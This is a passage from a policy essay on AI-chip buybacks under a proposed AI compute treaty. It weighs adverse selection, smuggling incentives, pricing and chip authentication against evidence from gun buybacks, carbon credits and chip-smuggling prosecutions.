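| Covert state project | 10,000 | $20,000 | $500,000 | $520,000 | 90% |

Multiplying each holder's chips by the chance of forbidden use gives its dangerous capacity. The total is about 11,250 H100-equivalents, of which the covert project accounts for 9,000. Three possible offers give these results:

| Offer | Who sells | Cost | Share of chips removed | Share of dangerous capacity removed |
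|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | University | $2 million | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| $25,000 | University and cloud firm | $130 million | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| $75,000 | Everyone but the covert project | $7.9 billion | 91% | 20% |

At the highest offer, the government spends nearly $8 billion, and the covert project can still reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in little more than a day. To buy out the project at a uniform price, the government would have to pay every holder more than $520,000 per chip, or about $60 billion in total. About $55 billion would go to holders who would have accepted far less. Even then, the state might refuse, because selling would reveal that the project existed.

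The percentages depend on the invented numbers, but the pattern depends only on the assumption that the people most likely to misuse chips also value them most. This seems true of covert projects but not of the bankrupt firm, whose chips are risky because its creditors will sell to anyone. Voluntary purchase works best for stocks like the firm's, and it worked for Kazakhstan's poorly guarded uranium.

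### What American gun buybacks collected

The closest evidence on voluntary offers comes from American cities that buy guns from residents who could legally keep them. Police usually pay $25 to $450 per gun, ask few questions and destroy what they receive.

The clearest test of which guns a buyback attracts comes from Milwaukee. *Missing the target*, by Kuhn, Nie and colleagues, compared 941 handguns from the county's 1994–96 buybacks with handguns used in killings and suicides there at about the same time.

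| Type of handgun | Buybacks | Homicides | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic pistol | About 33% | About 67% | 40% |
| Small caliber | Over 75% | 24% | 32% |

The buyback guns also tended to be older models. Defunct companies had made 15% of them, compared with 7% of the guns used in deaths. Buybacks in other cities had similar results. In Sacramento in 1993, nearly a quarter of the guns did not work (Route Fifty, *Could a National Buy Back Program Reduce Gun Violence in America?*, 2019). Philadelphia held 34 buybacks between 2019 and 2021 and collected 1,059 guns for $93,350, or about $88 each. Nearly half were revolvers and only one was an AR-15 (Ratcliffe and Huffer, *Quasi-experimental study finding no localised gun crime or call reduction*, 2023).

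Seattle's buyback of September 1992 shows that a program can collect working guns of the right type and still get them from the wrong people. It paid $50 a gun and collected 1,772 guns in six days, more than nine in ten of them handguns. *Money for Guns*, by Callahan, Rivara and Koepsell, reports a survey of 500 of the sellers, who said that 83% of the guns worked. But the sellers' average age was 51, and only 2.4% were under 21, although the shooting of three teenagers had prompted the program. Nearly three-quarters said they wanted a safe way to get rid of an unwanted gun. Two-thirds still owned other guns afterward, and 3% planned to spend the money on another gun or donate it to the National Rifle Association. Only 55% of the people who received the survey returned it, and those who did may have been more law-abiding than the rest.

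Seattle's gun buyback could attract sellers with $50 and a police counter because many people don't know how to dispose of a handgun safely. But the owner of a working H100 can sell it to someone else, so an offer below the second-hand price would attract mostly chips that were broken or that no one else wanted.

### Whether the buybacks reduced crime

The largest study, *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, found records of 339 buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015. Half of them collected 157 guns or fewer. Its main test used FBI crime reports covering 94 buybacks in 43 cities. It compared the change in gun crime after each buyback with the change over the same months in cities without one. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effects of national trends and permanent differences between cities.

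The 2025 version of *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* found no drop in gun crime and ruled out, with 95% confidence, a drop of more than 1.2% in the first year. It also found no effect on gun homicides or suicides in death records. Gun crime rose by about 7% in the first two months, possibly because criminals expected fewer victims to be armed, but that result looks fragile because it was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test. Ratcliffe and Huffer looked closer to the buyback sites because citywide figures might hide local effects. They tested twenty combinations of distance and time, from 4,000 to 8,000 feet and from one to four weeks, and found no effect.

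These results don't prove adverse selection, because the programs were so small that their effect might not have shown up even if they had collected exactly the guns most likely to be used in crimes. The median buyback collected four guns per 10,000 county residents. Americans own about 12,000 guns per 10,000 people, so it removed roughly one gun in 3,000. Removing that share at random would be expected to reduce gun crime by a few hundredths of a percent. Wheeler (2022), in *gun buy back programs probably dont work*, estimates that city buybacks would have to be about twenty times larger for a reduction to stand out from normal variation.

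Callahan and colleagues raise the same problem in Seattle, where they say the buyback removed less than 1% of the handguns in the city's homes. That figure appears to be too low. Their telephone survey found handguns in 14% of households, or about 33,000 homes, so the 1,700 handguns collected would be about 5% of the total if each home had one and about 2.5% if each had two. Even at that scale, the buyback produced no significant change in crimes, injuries or deaths over the next six months, although six months of data from one city could easily miss a small effect.

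The crime studies therefore show that small voluntary buybacks do not reduce crime, but they do not show why. The Milwaukee comparison is better evidence of adverse selection because it is based directly on which guns people turned in.

### Why voluntary sales would not reassure a rival

Scher and colleagues considered voluntary submission of chips for monitoring and rejected it. They accept that it would be politically easier, but argue that some owners would refuse. Even if both governments took part, China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips, and that suspicion could bring down the agreement.

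The four-holder example shows why a large handover would not reveal whether a government still has hidden chips. Suppose two governments each offer $75,000, but only one has the covert project. In both countries the university, the cloud firm and the lab sell, so each government can display the same 105,200 surrendered chips, and a rival cannot tell from the display whether another 10,000 exist.

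A voluntary program also gives everyone who stays away an innocent explanation. If inspectors found 5,000 unsubmitted chips in a warehouse, the owner could say that the price was too low. Under a compulsory rule, keeping those chips would be a violation. The rule would not by itself reveal hidden chips, however, and a government running a covert project would not enforce it against its own staff.

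MIRI's draft therefore makes declaration compulsory and uses payment to make that duty easier to accept. Governments could buy chips and install them in monitored facilities, or owners could retain ownership and house their chips there. Subsidized electricity might persuade some owners to move their chips. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repaired them and used them somewhere unmonitored.

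Storage should be much cheaper than purchase, because the owner keeps most of the value of continuing to use the chips. The profitable lab in the example would not sell for less than $60,000 a chip, but it might accept monitored storage for little more than the cost of the disruption. The covert project would still refuse, because monitoring would end the secrecy it values. An electricity subsidy alone would be a weak incentive. An H100 draws 700 watts, so running it for a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $490, less than 2% of the chip's price in 2025.

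Scher and colleagues seem to be realistic about these payments. They rate storage and compensation as very useful to a government rounding up its own country's clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, but of no particular use for clusters of 10,000 or more, which officials can find without paying anyone. They rate the payments as no more than somewhat useful for convincing other countries, whatever the cluster size. These ratings are the judgment of MIRI's researchers rather than trial results.

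### What a voluntary offer could still achieve

Adverse selection is a serious flaw if the purpose is to remove dangerous chips directly, but it can help inspectors search for them, because each honest owner who comes forward leaves one fewer to investigate. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most existing capacity, leaving detection for whatever remains hidden.

Suppose sales records point to 2,000 unaccounted-for small clusters in a country, five of which are covert. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If foreign inspectors chose sites at random, they would expect to find a covert cluster about once in 20 years. If 1,900 honest owners sold or declared their chips, the inspectors would expect to find one in the first year. The benefit depends on whether officials can match these chips to the records. It would also be smaller if the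 covert clusters never appeared in the records, for instance because a state bought its chips through front companies abroad.

The offer would also have to be good enough that honest owners rarely refused it. At $25,000 in the four-holder example, both the lab and the covert project refuse, so a refusal does little to distinguish them. At $75,000, only the covert project refuses. A program that offered a low price would therefore produce much less information than it could, but a very high price would encourage people to acquire new chips just to sell them to the government.

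Buying unwanted chips could also deprive a covert project of spare parts. Once new chips go only to monitored sites, a hidden cluster would have to buy replacements second-hand. A broken board may still have usable memory or power components, and a skilled technician might build one working unit from two defective ones. A chip buyback could therefore gain more from broken units than a gun buyback does, and MIRI's draft treats broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction. It is unclear how much buying them would hamper a covert project, because it could stockpile spares before the agreement began.

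### Changing who comes forward

The simplest ways to enlarge a program are to raise the flat price, advertise more or make delivery easier. These measures bring in more chips, but mostly of the same kinds, because they appeal to owners who were already close to selling. Baltimore's 1974 buyback paid $50 for any gun, no questions asked, and collected about 13,500, far more than most later programs. Homicides and gun assaults in the city still rose by more than half afterward, according to *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, though one city's experience cannot show what caused the rise.

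Paying by capability changes which chips owners sell. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is about an eighth as fast as an H100, so a flat $10,000 per chip would amount to about $80,000 per H100-equivalent for V100s and $10,000 for H100s. Owners would sell their V100s and keep the rest. Paying per H100-equivalent removes that distortion, and a premium for large clusters would better reflect the danger they pose.

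Boston's gun buybacks offer some support for this approach. The 1993 buyback accepted any type of gun, and only about half were handguns, the type criminals most often use. In 2006 the city offered a $200 gift card for each handgun and nothing for rifles or shotguns, and more than 85% of the 1,019 guns it collected were handguns. The city also required proof of residence and put its collection points in high-crime areas. Shootings fell by 30% over the next four years, but the buyback was part of a wider campaign against violence, so it probably contributed little to the decline. Targeted payment can evidently change the type of item people bring in, though Seattle's experience suggests it may not change the type of person who takes part.

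Bonuses for complete inventories would discourage owners from selling some chips and keeping others, as two-thirds of sellers in Seattle's gun buyback did with their guns. Officials would compare what an owner surrendered with the sales records of chip designers, server makers and distributors, and pay the bonus only if everything matched. At a price of $25,000 per chip and a 20% bonus, a company with 1,000 H100s that held back 100 would lose $2.5 million in payments and the whole $5 million bonus, or $75,000 for each chip it kept. If it held back only ten, it would lose $525,000 for each. A company that had resold some of its chips could still claim the bonus by naming the buyer, which would give inspectors another lead.

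This scheme changes which chips each owner surrenders but does little about owners who surrender none. They forgo only $30,000 per chip, the price plus the bonus, which would matter little to a covert project. The scheme also depends on accurate records, and these would be poorest for smuggled chips.

An amnesty can persuade some holders to sell when a buyback price alone would not. For example, a small company might have smuggled H100s that it values at $20,000 each for its own use. If it expects to be fined $30,000 per chip for coming forward, it will refuse an offer of $25,000. If the government waives the fines, the company will accept, because the offer exceeds what the chips are worth to it. An amnesty therefore also attracts chips that have already escaped controls once. It has no effect on a government that is keeping chips for strategic reasons.

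An amnesty that offers no payment, like the one for illegal guns in New South Wales, has to rely on the fear of getting caught. A company that values a chip at $20,000 and sees a 10% chance of discovery will keep it unless the penalty is above $200,000. A deadline matters because without one, the company could keep using its chips and come forward only when inspectors got close. Officials would also have to resist offering anonymity. It might attract more smugglers, but inspectors would not learn the names of the suppliers, who may have sold to others. Many holders would be Chinese companies with chips that left the United States in breach of American export rules, so an amnesty from Beijing alone might not reassure them.

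Of these measures, only rewards for informants are aimed at holders who would never sell. A covert project with 10,000 chips needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom could report it. If 100 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 63%. With ten people, it is under 10%. A $100 million reward for exposing the project in the four-holder example would cost $10,000 per chip, whereas buying the chips would cost more than $520,000 each.

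Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents, well above their rating for compensation. Their draft provides asylum, secret reporting channels and protection from retaliation, but mentions payment only as an option, which governments might see as paying citizens to betray their countries. For someone inside a secret state program, asylum for the whole family may matter more than money. A large reward would also attract false reports, and even true reports would have to be checked. Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection on its soil.

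## Setting the price without paying for new or smuggled chips

A price high enough to win over reluctant owners can also create new supply. This happens whenever

buyback price > cost of making or acquiring a chip + transport + expected penalty

A seller's expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times what they would then lose, which is zero if a program accepts any chip from anyone. Transport costs little relative to the chips' value. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists one smuggler who was a college student and got six A100s (the H100's predecessor) into China. Whether the program ends up paying for new or smuggled chips therefore depends mostly on how its offer compares with what a chip costs to make or buy.

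### What a chip costs to make and what its owner wants for it

Nvidia spends about $6,400 to make a B200, the successor to the H100, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 of that and packaging for $1,100. The figure leaves out research and development, which Nvidia has already paid for and would not pay for again to make one more chip. Tom's Hardware cites an analyst's estimate that an H100 costs about $3,100 to make.

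Customers pay several times as much. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that the B200 would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. He has also said that Nvidia earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of the H100's generation, or about $25,000 each by Epoch AI's calculation.

An owner deciding whether to sell a chip will consider what it earns. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, a chip rented 70% of the time would bring in about $17,000 a year. If half of that pays for the server, building, electricity and staff, the other half would add up to about $17,000 over two more years. To persuade this owner to sell, an offer would have to be more than five times what the chip cost to make.

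Chinese black-market prices are far higher. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) found servers with the B300, an upgraded B200, on sale for up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times the American price. A week later, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) put the going price at about $3 million. Such a server normally holds eight chips.

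Suppose a government offered $30,000 per H100-equivalent, close to what an H100 cost in 2025 by Scher and colleagues' estimate. The costs in the table come from these reports and from a reseller's price guide, Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), a weak source that still gives a rough idea of used prices. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an A100 as about a third of one.

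| Chip | Cost to the seller | Payment | Gain or loss before transport and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, at the factory | $3,100 | $30,000 | Gain of $26,900 |
| B200, at the factory | $6,400 | $75,000 | Gain of $68,600 |
| B200, new, at Huang's 2024 price | $30,000–40,000 | $75,000 | Gain of $35,000–45,000 |
| B300, new, in an American server, late 2026 | $70,000–85,000 | $75,000 | Roughly even |
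| A100, used, April 2026 | $2,800–4,500 | $9,500 | Gain of $5,000–6,700 |
| B300, Chinese black market, late 2026 | $375,000–425,000 | $75,000 | Loss of at least $300,000 |

Only Nvidia and a handful of other companies could exploit the first two rows, since nobody else can have these chips made. As long as they can sell everything they produce, they gain nothing from a buyback at the market price. But if an agreement or a slump took away their ordinary customers while the factories kept running, the government would become their best customer, paying them to make chips for destruction. A slump is plausible, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late 2026.

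Anyone with some capital could exploit the used A100s. They are also getting easier to buy, because the trading platform Compute Exchange opened a market for used A100s and H100s in July (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026).

A used A100 costs about $9,000–14,000 per H100-equivalent, so if a program paid purely by computing speed, any higher rate would invite traders to buy A100s and hand them in. But the owner of a busy H100 would not accept a price that low. The program would therefore need a separate price for each chip model, no higher than that model's market price. Krueger's suggested mark-up would let traders profit on every model on the list.

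### Rats, waste gas and printed guns

In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi, worried about plague, paid hunters to kill rats in the city's new sewers. It then offered the public a small bounty for each tail. Officials soon noticed live rats without tails, presumably because people were releasing them to breed. Health inspectors also found that people were bringing rats in from the countryside and raising rats on farms at the edge of the city. The historian Michael Vann documented the episode from colonial archives.

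In a better-known story, British officials in Delhi paid for dead cobras until residents began to breed them. The evidence for it is weak. The German economist Horst Siebert made it famous in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, but nobody seems to have traced it to a colonial-era record.

The closest parallel to chips comes from the carbon market. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 counted as preventing 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. Factories in developing countries could earn credits for this and sell them to companies and governments in richer countries. Some could earn more from destroying the gas than from selling the refrigerant. In 2007 the legal scholar Michael Wara estimated that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would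 cost less than €100 million.

The officials who wrote the rules had foreseen the danger, so they admitted only factories with several years of operating history and capped the waste gas for which each could earn credits. These limits seem to have helped, but imperfectly. Lambert Schneider found that some plants produced more waste gas per tonne of refrigerant when they could earn credits than when they could not. In 2015 Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian plants, which came under a separate part of the treaty, produced more waste gas than ever before once they could earn credits for producing more. Neither finding proves that managers did this deliberately, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the timing so well.

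American gun buybacks have had the same problem on a small scale. In August 2022, a man took dozens of gun parts made on a cheap 3D printer to a buyback in Utica, New York, and said he left with $21,000 in gift cards. The state attorney general's office then gave staff more discretion over what to pay and required printed guns to be able to fire more than once. In July 2022, a man in Houston turned in 62 printed guns for $50 each and said they cost about $3 each to make. Both men wanted to embarrass the programs, and they showed how quickly someone can respond to a generous flat price.

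AI chips are much harder to make than printed guns, so a government need not worry about thousands of amateur producers. The greater risk is a few large, sophisticated producers, as with HFC-23. They have good lawyers and could make billions of dollars that the government never intended to pay them, while following every rule.

### When the payment buys a replacement

A buyback can also fail even when every chip it collects is old and legally owned, because sellers may spend the money on better chips. In the summer of 2009, the US government's Cash for Clunkers program paid drivers $3,500 or $4,500 to trade in a car with poor fuel economy for a more efficient new one. Dealers destroyed the old engines by running them with a solution that hardened inside. The program scrapped nearly 680,000 cars for about $2.85 billion, but it did not reduce the number of cars on the road, because each seller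 had to buy another.

That was the intention, since the government wanted to help carmakers through a recession, but the stimulus faded quickly. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi estimated that the program caused about 370,000 extra car purchases in two months, and that buyers would have made almost all of them within the following months anyway. A chip program that paid cash would not require anyone to buy a replacement, but many sellers would want one.

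For example, a company that sold 1,000 H100s at $25,000 each would receive $25 million. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of the B200 version in Nvidia's most common system at $33,000–42,000. At the middle of that range, the company could buy about 670 of them, equivalent to nearly 1,700 H100s. At American server prices in late 2026, it could buy the equivalent of only about 800 H100s. The government would then have paid for all of the company's computing power but removed only a fifth of it.

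Over the longer run, sellers benefit because the money they receive can buy more computing performance. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. The largest owners also have an immediate use for cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five US hyperscalers would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. If they received tens of billions of dollars for old chips, they would probably spend much of it on new data centers.

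Replacement matters less if every new chip goes to a monitored site. Exchanging untracked chips for tracked ones might be worthwhile even if total computing power rose.

### Smuggling and the price gap between countries

Sellers could also bring in chips from countries outside the program. Smuggling networks that could do this already exist, although they now mostly carry chips the other way, into China. Epoch AI estimates that about 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier made a similar estimate for 2024, with a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

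The ranges are wide because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. Customs data give some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

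The biggest prosecution began in March 2026, when American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and two colleagues diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Southeast Asian intermediaries, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits (BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* summarizes the case). Days later the authorities arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. These are allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI estimates that the Super Micro case alone involved about 80,000 chips.

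The profit comes from the price gap, which changes quickly with the rules. In Epoch AI's cases from 2024 and 2025, smuggled chips typically sold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. After a crackdown in 2026, servers with five-year-old A100s tripled in price, to as much as $82,000 (James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers. 方 reports that rents for B300s then rose by nearly 10% in China, while in the United States they fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that the seller GPU Mart linked the new rule to a surge of B300s offered for resale, and that a vendor in Shenzhen also had Russian and Iranian customers.

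A buyback could itself make smuggling profitable if it pays more for chips than they cost elsewhere. Suppose the participating countries pay $30,000 for an H100 that sells for $22,000 in a country outside the program, and shipping costs $500. A trader who gets caught loses the $30,000 payment and pays a $30,000 fine, so a 10% risk of being caught adds an expected loss of $6,000. The trader's total expected cost is then $28,500, which is less than the buyback pays. If the risk rises to 15%, the expected cost becomes $31,500 and the trade is no longer profitable.

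Governments would not always want to stop sellers from bringing in chips from a country outside the agreement. If that country has no chip factory and the agreement controls all the factories that could supply it, every chip that leaves reduces the stock that inspectors cannot see. Buying 50,000 H100s from such a country at $8,000 above the local price would cost an extra $400 million, which is probably less than it would cost to find and monitor them there. But the country's hospitals and universities could lose hardware they rely on.

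The inflow is harmful if the outside country can restock, because the buyback then subsidizes its next generation of chips. It also wastes money if the chips come from monitored data centers in another participating country, where they were already under control.

At late-2026 prices, however, the greater danger is that chips will be smuggled out of the United States. A smuggler who bought B300s there for $78,000 each and sold them in China for $400,000 each would make an average of $222,000 per chip even if a quarter of the shipments were lost. A fine would have to be nearly $900,000 for each chip caught to remove that profit. Prison would deter individuals more effectively. A buyback at the American price could not outbid Chinese buyers.

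Paying the same price everywhere, which is sensible for guns, would be seriously difficult for AI chips because they sell for about five times as much in China as in the United States. At the American price, many Chinese holders would hide their chips. At the Chinese price, about $150,000 per H100-equivalent, buying the stock that existed at the end of 2025 would cost $3 trillion. Part of the Chinese premium would disappear if an agreement let Chinese companies rent computing power in monitored data centers, so governments should probably allow this before they set a common price.

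### Cut-off dates and production controls

The simplest protection is to pay only for chips that left the factory before a cut-off date. Officials would check serial numbers against the records of chip designers and factories. The date would have to be earlier than the first public announcement, so that nobody could stock up in time. The car scrappage program similarly required drivers to show they had registered and insured the old car for at least a year, which kept dealers from buying wrecks and trading them in.

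A cut-off date excludes newly made chips if their serial numbers are genuine. It does less to exclude smuggled chips, because all the chips in the Super Micro case would pass a test based only on age. The records also show who first bought each chip, so officials could refuse to pay for one that had ended up in the wrong country. But refusing payment would give the owner a strong reason to keep the chip.

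Controls on production address the cause more directly. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips, which would also prevent a factory from secretly supplying the buyback. The United States and its allies could already control most production. Hudson Institute cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000. But at $30,000 per H100-equivalent, even Huawei's output would be worth about $5–12 billion a year, so China would have to accept the same controls.

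If governments halt production before they fix the buyback price, existing chips will become scarce and their owners will ask for more, as sellers of A100s did in China. The safest order is to base the buyback price on market prices from a date before the negotiations, then control production, and only then start paying. Compulsory surrender would make this easier, since owners can reject a voluntary offer and wait for a higher one.

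### Falling prices, quotas and payment in computing time

A government could also announce that its offer will fall every month, to reward early sellers and discourage anyone from making chips to sell to it later. Owners gain by selling early only if the offer falls by more each month than the chip earns. The H100 in the earlier example earns about $700 a month after other costs, so a $20,000 offer would have to fall by more than 3.5% a month to persuade its owner to sell early. Making new H100s for the buyback would remain profitable until the offer fell to $3,100.

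Such a schedule also assumes that chips steadily lose value, and recently some have not. *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (星島日報, 2026) reports that H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in a year. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) describes a dispute over how long chips keep their value. The investor Michael Burry accuses technology companies of stretching out depreciation to inflate their profits. The research firm Alpine Macro replies that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new, and that old chips are still good enough to answer users' queries. If Alpine Macro is right, prices set in advance could soon fall below what the chips can earn in use, and owners would stop selling.

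Quotas work better against people who buy chips to resell. Each registered owner could sell only as many chips as it had declared on the cut-off date, so a trader who bought 10,000 more could not claim payment for them. The HFC-23 projects suggest that such limits help, since the Russian plants increased their output when the limits no longer constrained them. But an owner can still sell its full quota and buy replacements, unless the contract forbids it. Quotas are also of little use for the roughly 3.4 million H100-equivalents held by small or unknown owners, because many of them are not registered.

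Paying sellers in computing time instead of cash would make it harder for them to finance replacements. At $2.74 an hour, a $20,000 payment is worth about 7,300 hours, or ten months' use of an H100 in a monitored data center. The hours would have to be non-transferable, or the seller could sell them and use the cash to buy chips.

This would suit a university or a small AI company better than a bankrupt cloud firm, whose creditors want money. The parties would also need to agree on what an hour is worth. EconoTimes reports that the median advertised rate in the same week of October was $3.53 an hour, which would reduce the payment to less than eight months. The biggest drawback is that somebody has to keep chips running to supply the hours, so this method consolidates computing power more than it reduces it.

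### The total bill

No one has published a budget for buying the world's AI chips, but multiplying the stock by a price gives a rough estimate of the cost. The low price in the table is close to what used A100s cost per H100-equivalent, and the high price is what xAI paid per chip for Colossus. The stock for the end of 2026 is a projection from recent growth.

| Stock (H100-equivalents) | At $10,000 | At $20,000 | At $35,000 |
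|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million, end of 2025 | $200 billion | $400 billion | $700 billion |
| 50 million, end of 2026 | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $1.75 trillion |

The middle estimate for the 2025 stock, $400 billion, is more than twenty times what Russia earned from its uranium, but it is less daunting compared with the AI industry's spending. Microsoft alone planned $190 billion of capital spending for its 2026 fiscal year, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Based on company guidance, the five hyperscalers together planned to spend roughly $700 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, so the whole 2025 stock would cost about seven months of their spending. But companies expect a return on that investment, whereas taxpayers would be paying to give up computing power.

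These totals are probably too low for a compulsory program. They leave out servers, networks and buildings, which Epoch AI calls a substantial extra cost, and any compensation the law might require for lost business. One estimate for the H100 suggests that servers alone could add more than a third. Delay would also raise the totals by an average of $50 billion a month at the middle price, if the stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents in a year.

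Manufacturers could rebuild the stock for much less than governments would pay for it. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips made for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Those two years account for most of the 2025 stock, so a $400 billion buyback would cost about five times as much as the parts did.

Governments could spend less by leaving the hyperscalers' chips in monitored data centers and buying only from smaller and unknown owners. Those owners' 3.4 million H100-equivalents would cost about $68 billion at $20,000 each. Smuggled chips might need a separate budget. The 660,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate would cost $13 billion at the same price, but nearly $100 billion if the holders insisted on the price of a B300 in Shenzhen.

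## Checking that a surrendered chip is genuine

Paying tens of thousands of dollars for a chip gives people a reason to hand in fakes. A program that accepts a fake H100 loses the money and wrongly records a real one as retired while the holder still has it. If 1% of a million surrendered H100s were fake, up to 10,000 real ones could still be running. Authentication, establishing that an item is what its holder says it is, therefore matters to every member of a treaty as well as to whoever is paying.

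### Four ways to hand in the wrong thing

No government has had to authenticate surrendered AI accelerators. The closest evidence comes from the second-hand market for gaming cards and from one smuggling prosecution.

The crudest problem is a counterfeit that never contained the right chip. Wccftech's *Scammers Now Selling Fake NVIDIA RTX Graphics Cards With Glued-Down Plastic GPUs* describes cards with a piece of plastic where the processor should be.

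A relabeled chip is harder to spot because it is real silicon from a cheaper model. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes a case in which someone polished the markings off an older Nvidia chip, printed new ones and mounted it on a board that fits both models. The only visible difference was the position of one tiny resistor. Such fakes can be common among broken cards. TechSpot's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* reports that a Chinese technician found older chips in three of four faulty cards, which a customer had bought as RTX 4090s for about $1,400 each.

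Other sellers offer a genuine card with its most valuable parts missing. A buyer in Hong Kong insisted on meeting the seller of an RTX 4090 in person, took the card home and saw its decorative lights come on. A repairer then found that the processor and several memory chips were gone (Tom's Hardware's *Hong Kong RTX 4090 buyer shocked as purchase lacked GPU and VRAM*). In an H100 the processor and memory share one package, so removing them would leave an obvious gap on the board, but an inspector who counted servers without opening them would miss it.

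The fourth problem is that someone could replace a chip after it has passed inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* mentions a buyer who removed the processor and memory from a working card, then returned it to the seller.

The alleged substitution in the Super Micro smuggling case was far larger. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants set out thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in place of the real ones, including some for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. They allegedly reused some for a Commerce Department inspection that December, after using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds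 that one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space for its purchases.

One of the three defendants, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The company itself is not a defendant.

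If the allegations are accurate, an inspector could have exposed the replicas by switching on a few randomly chosen servers. The replicas might well have passed a check of serial numbers alone, because their stickers carried the numbers the inspectors expected.

### The checks, from cheapest to most expensive

Inspectors have five main kinds of check, and only three of them work on a chip that no longer runs.

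| Check | What a pass establishes | Works on a dead chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number against the maker's records | The maker sold a chip with this number, and nobody has handed it in before | Yes |
| Speed and memory tests | The chip performs like the claimed model | No |
| Cryptographic identity | This is one particular chip that Nvidia made | No |
| X-ray imaging | The package has the right parts in the right places | Yes |
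| Opening a sample | The silicon has the claimed design | Yes |

**Serial numbers.** Scanning a serial number takes seconds. The maker's records can show when the chip left the factory, who bought it and whether the maker has already replaced it under warranty. If two chips have the same number, at least one is a fake. But the number is on a sticker, which may not belong to the chip beneath it. The people who keep the records could also falsify them. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, over forged documents for illegal server exports. Those charges concern export papers, and nobody has alleged that production records were false. Inspectors would still be wise to obtain a copy of the records before anyone knows that a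 buyback is coming.

**Speed and memory tests.** Inspectors can connect the chip to their own server and run a large, standard calculation. An A100 relabeled as an H100 would reach only about a third of the expected speed, and it has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point format that the H100 uses. To test the memory, inspectors can fill all 80 gigabytes with random data and read it back. These tests don't rely on the maker's honesty. They suit a surrender program especially well because a seller gains by overstating what a chip can do, and relabeling a chip doesn't make it faster. In a monitored data center, by contrast, an owner who wants spare capacity would prefer inspectors to think the chips are slow.

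**Cryptographic identity.** Nvidia burns a different private key, a secret number, into each H100. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys its own copies of the private one. Only the chip that holds the private key can sign with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

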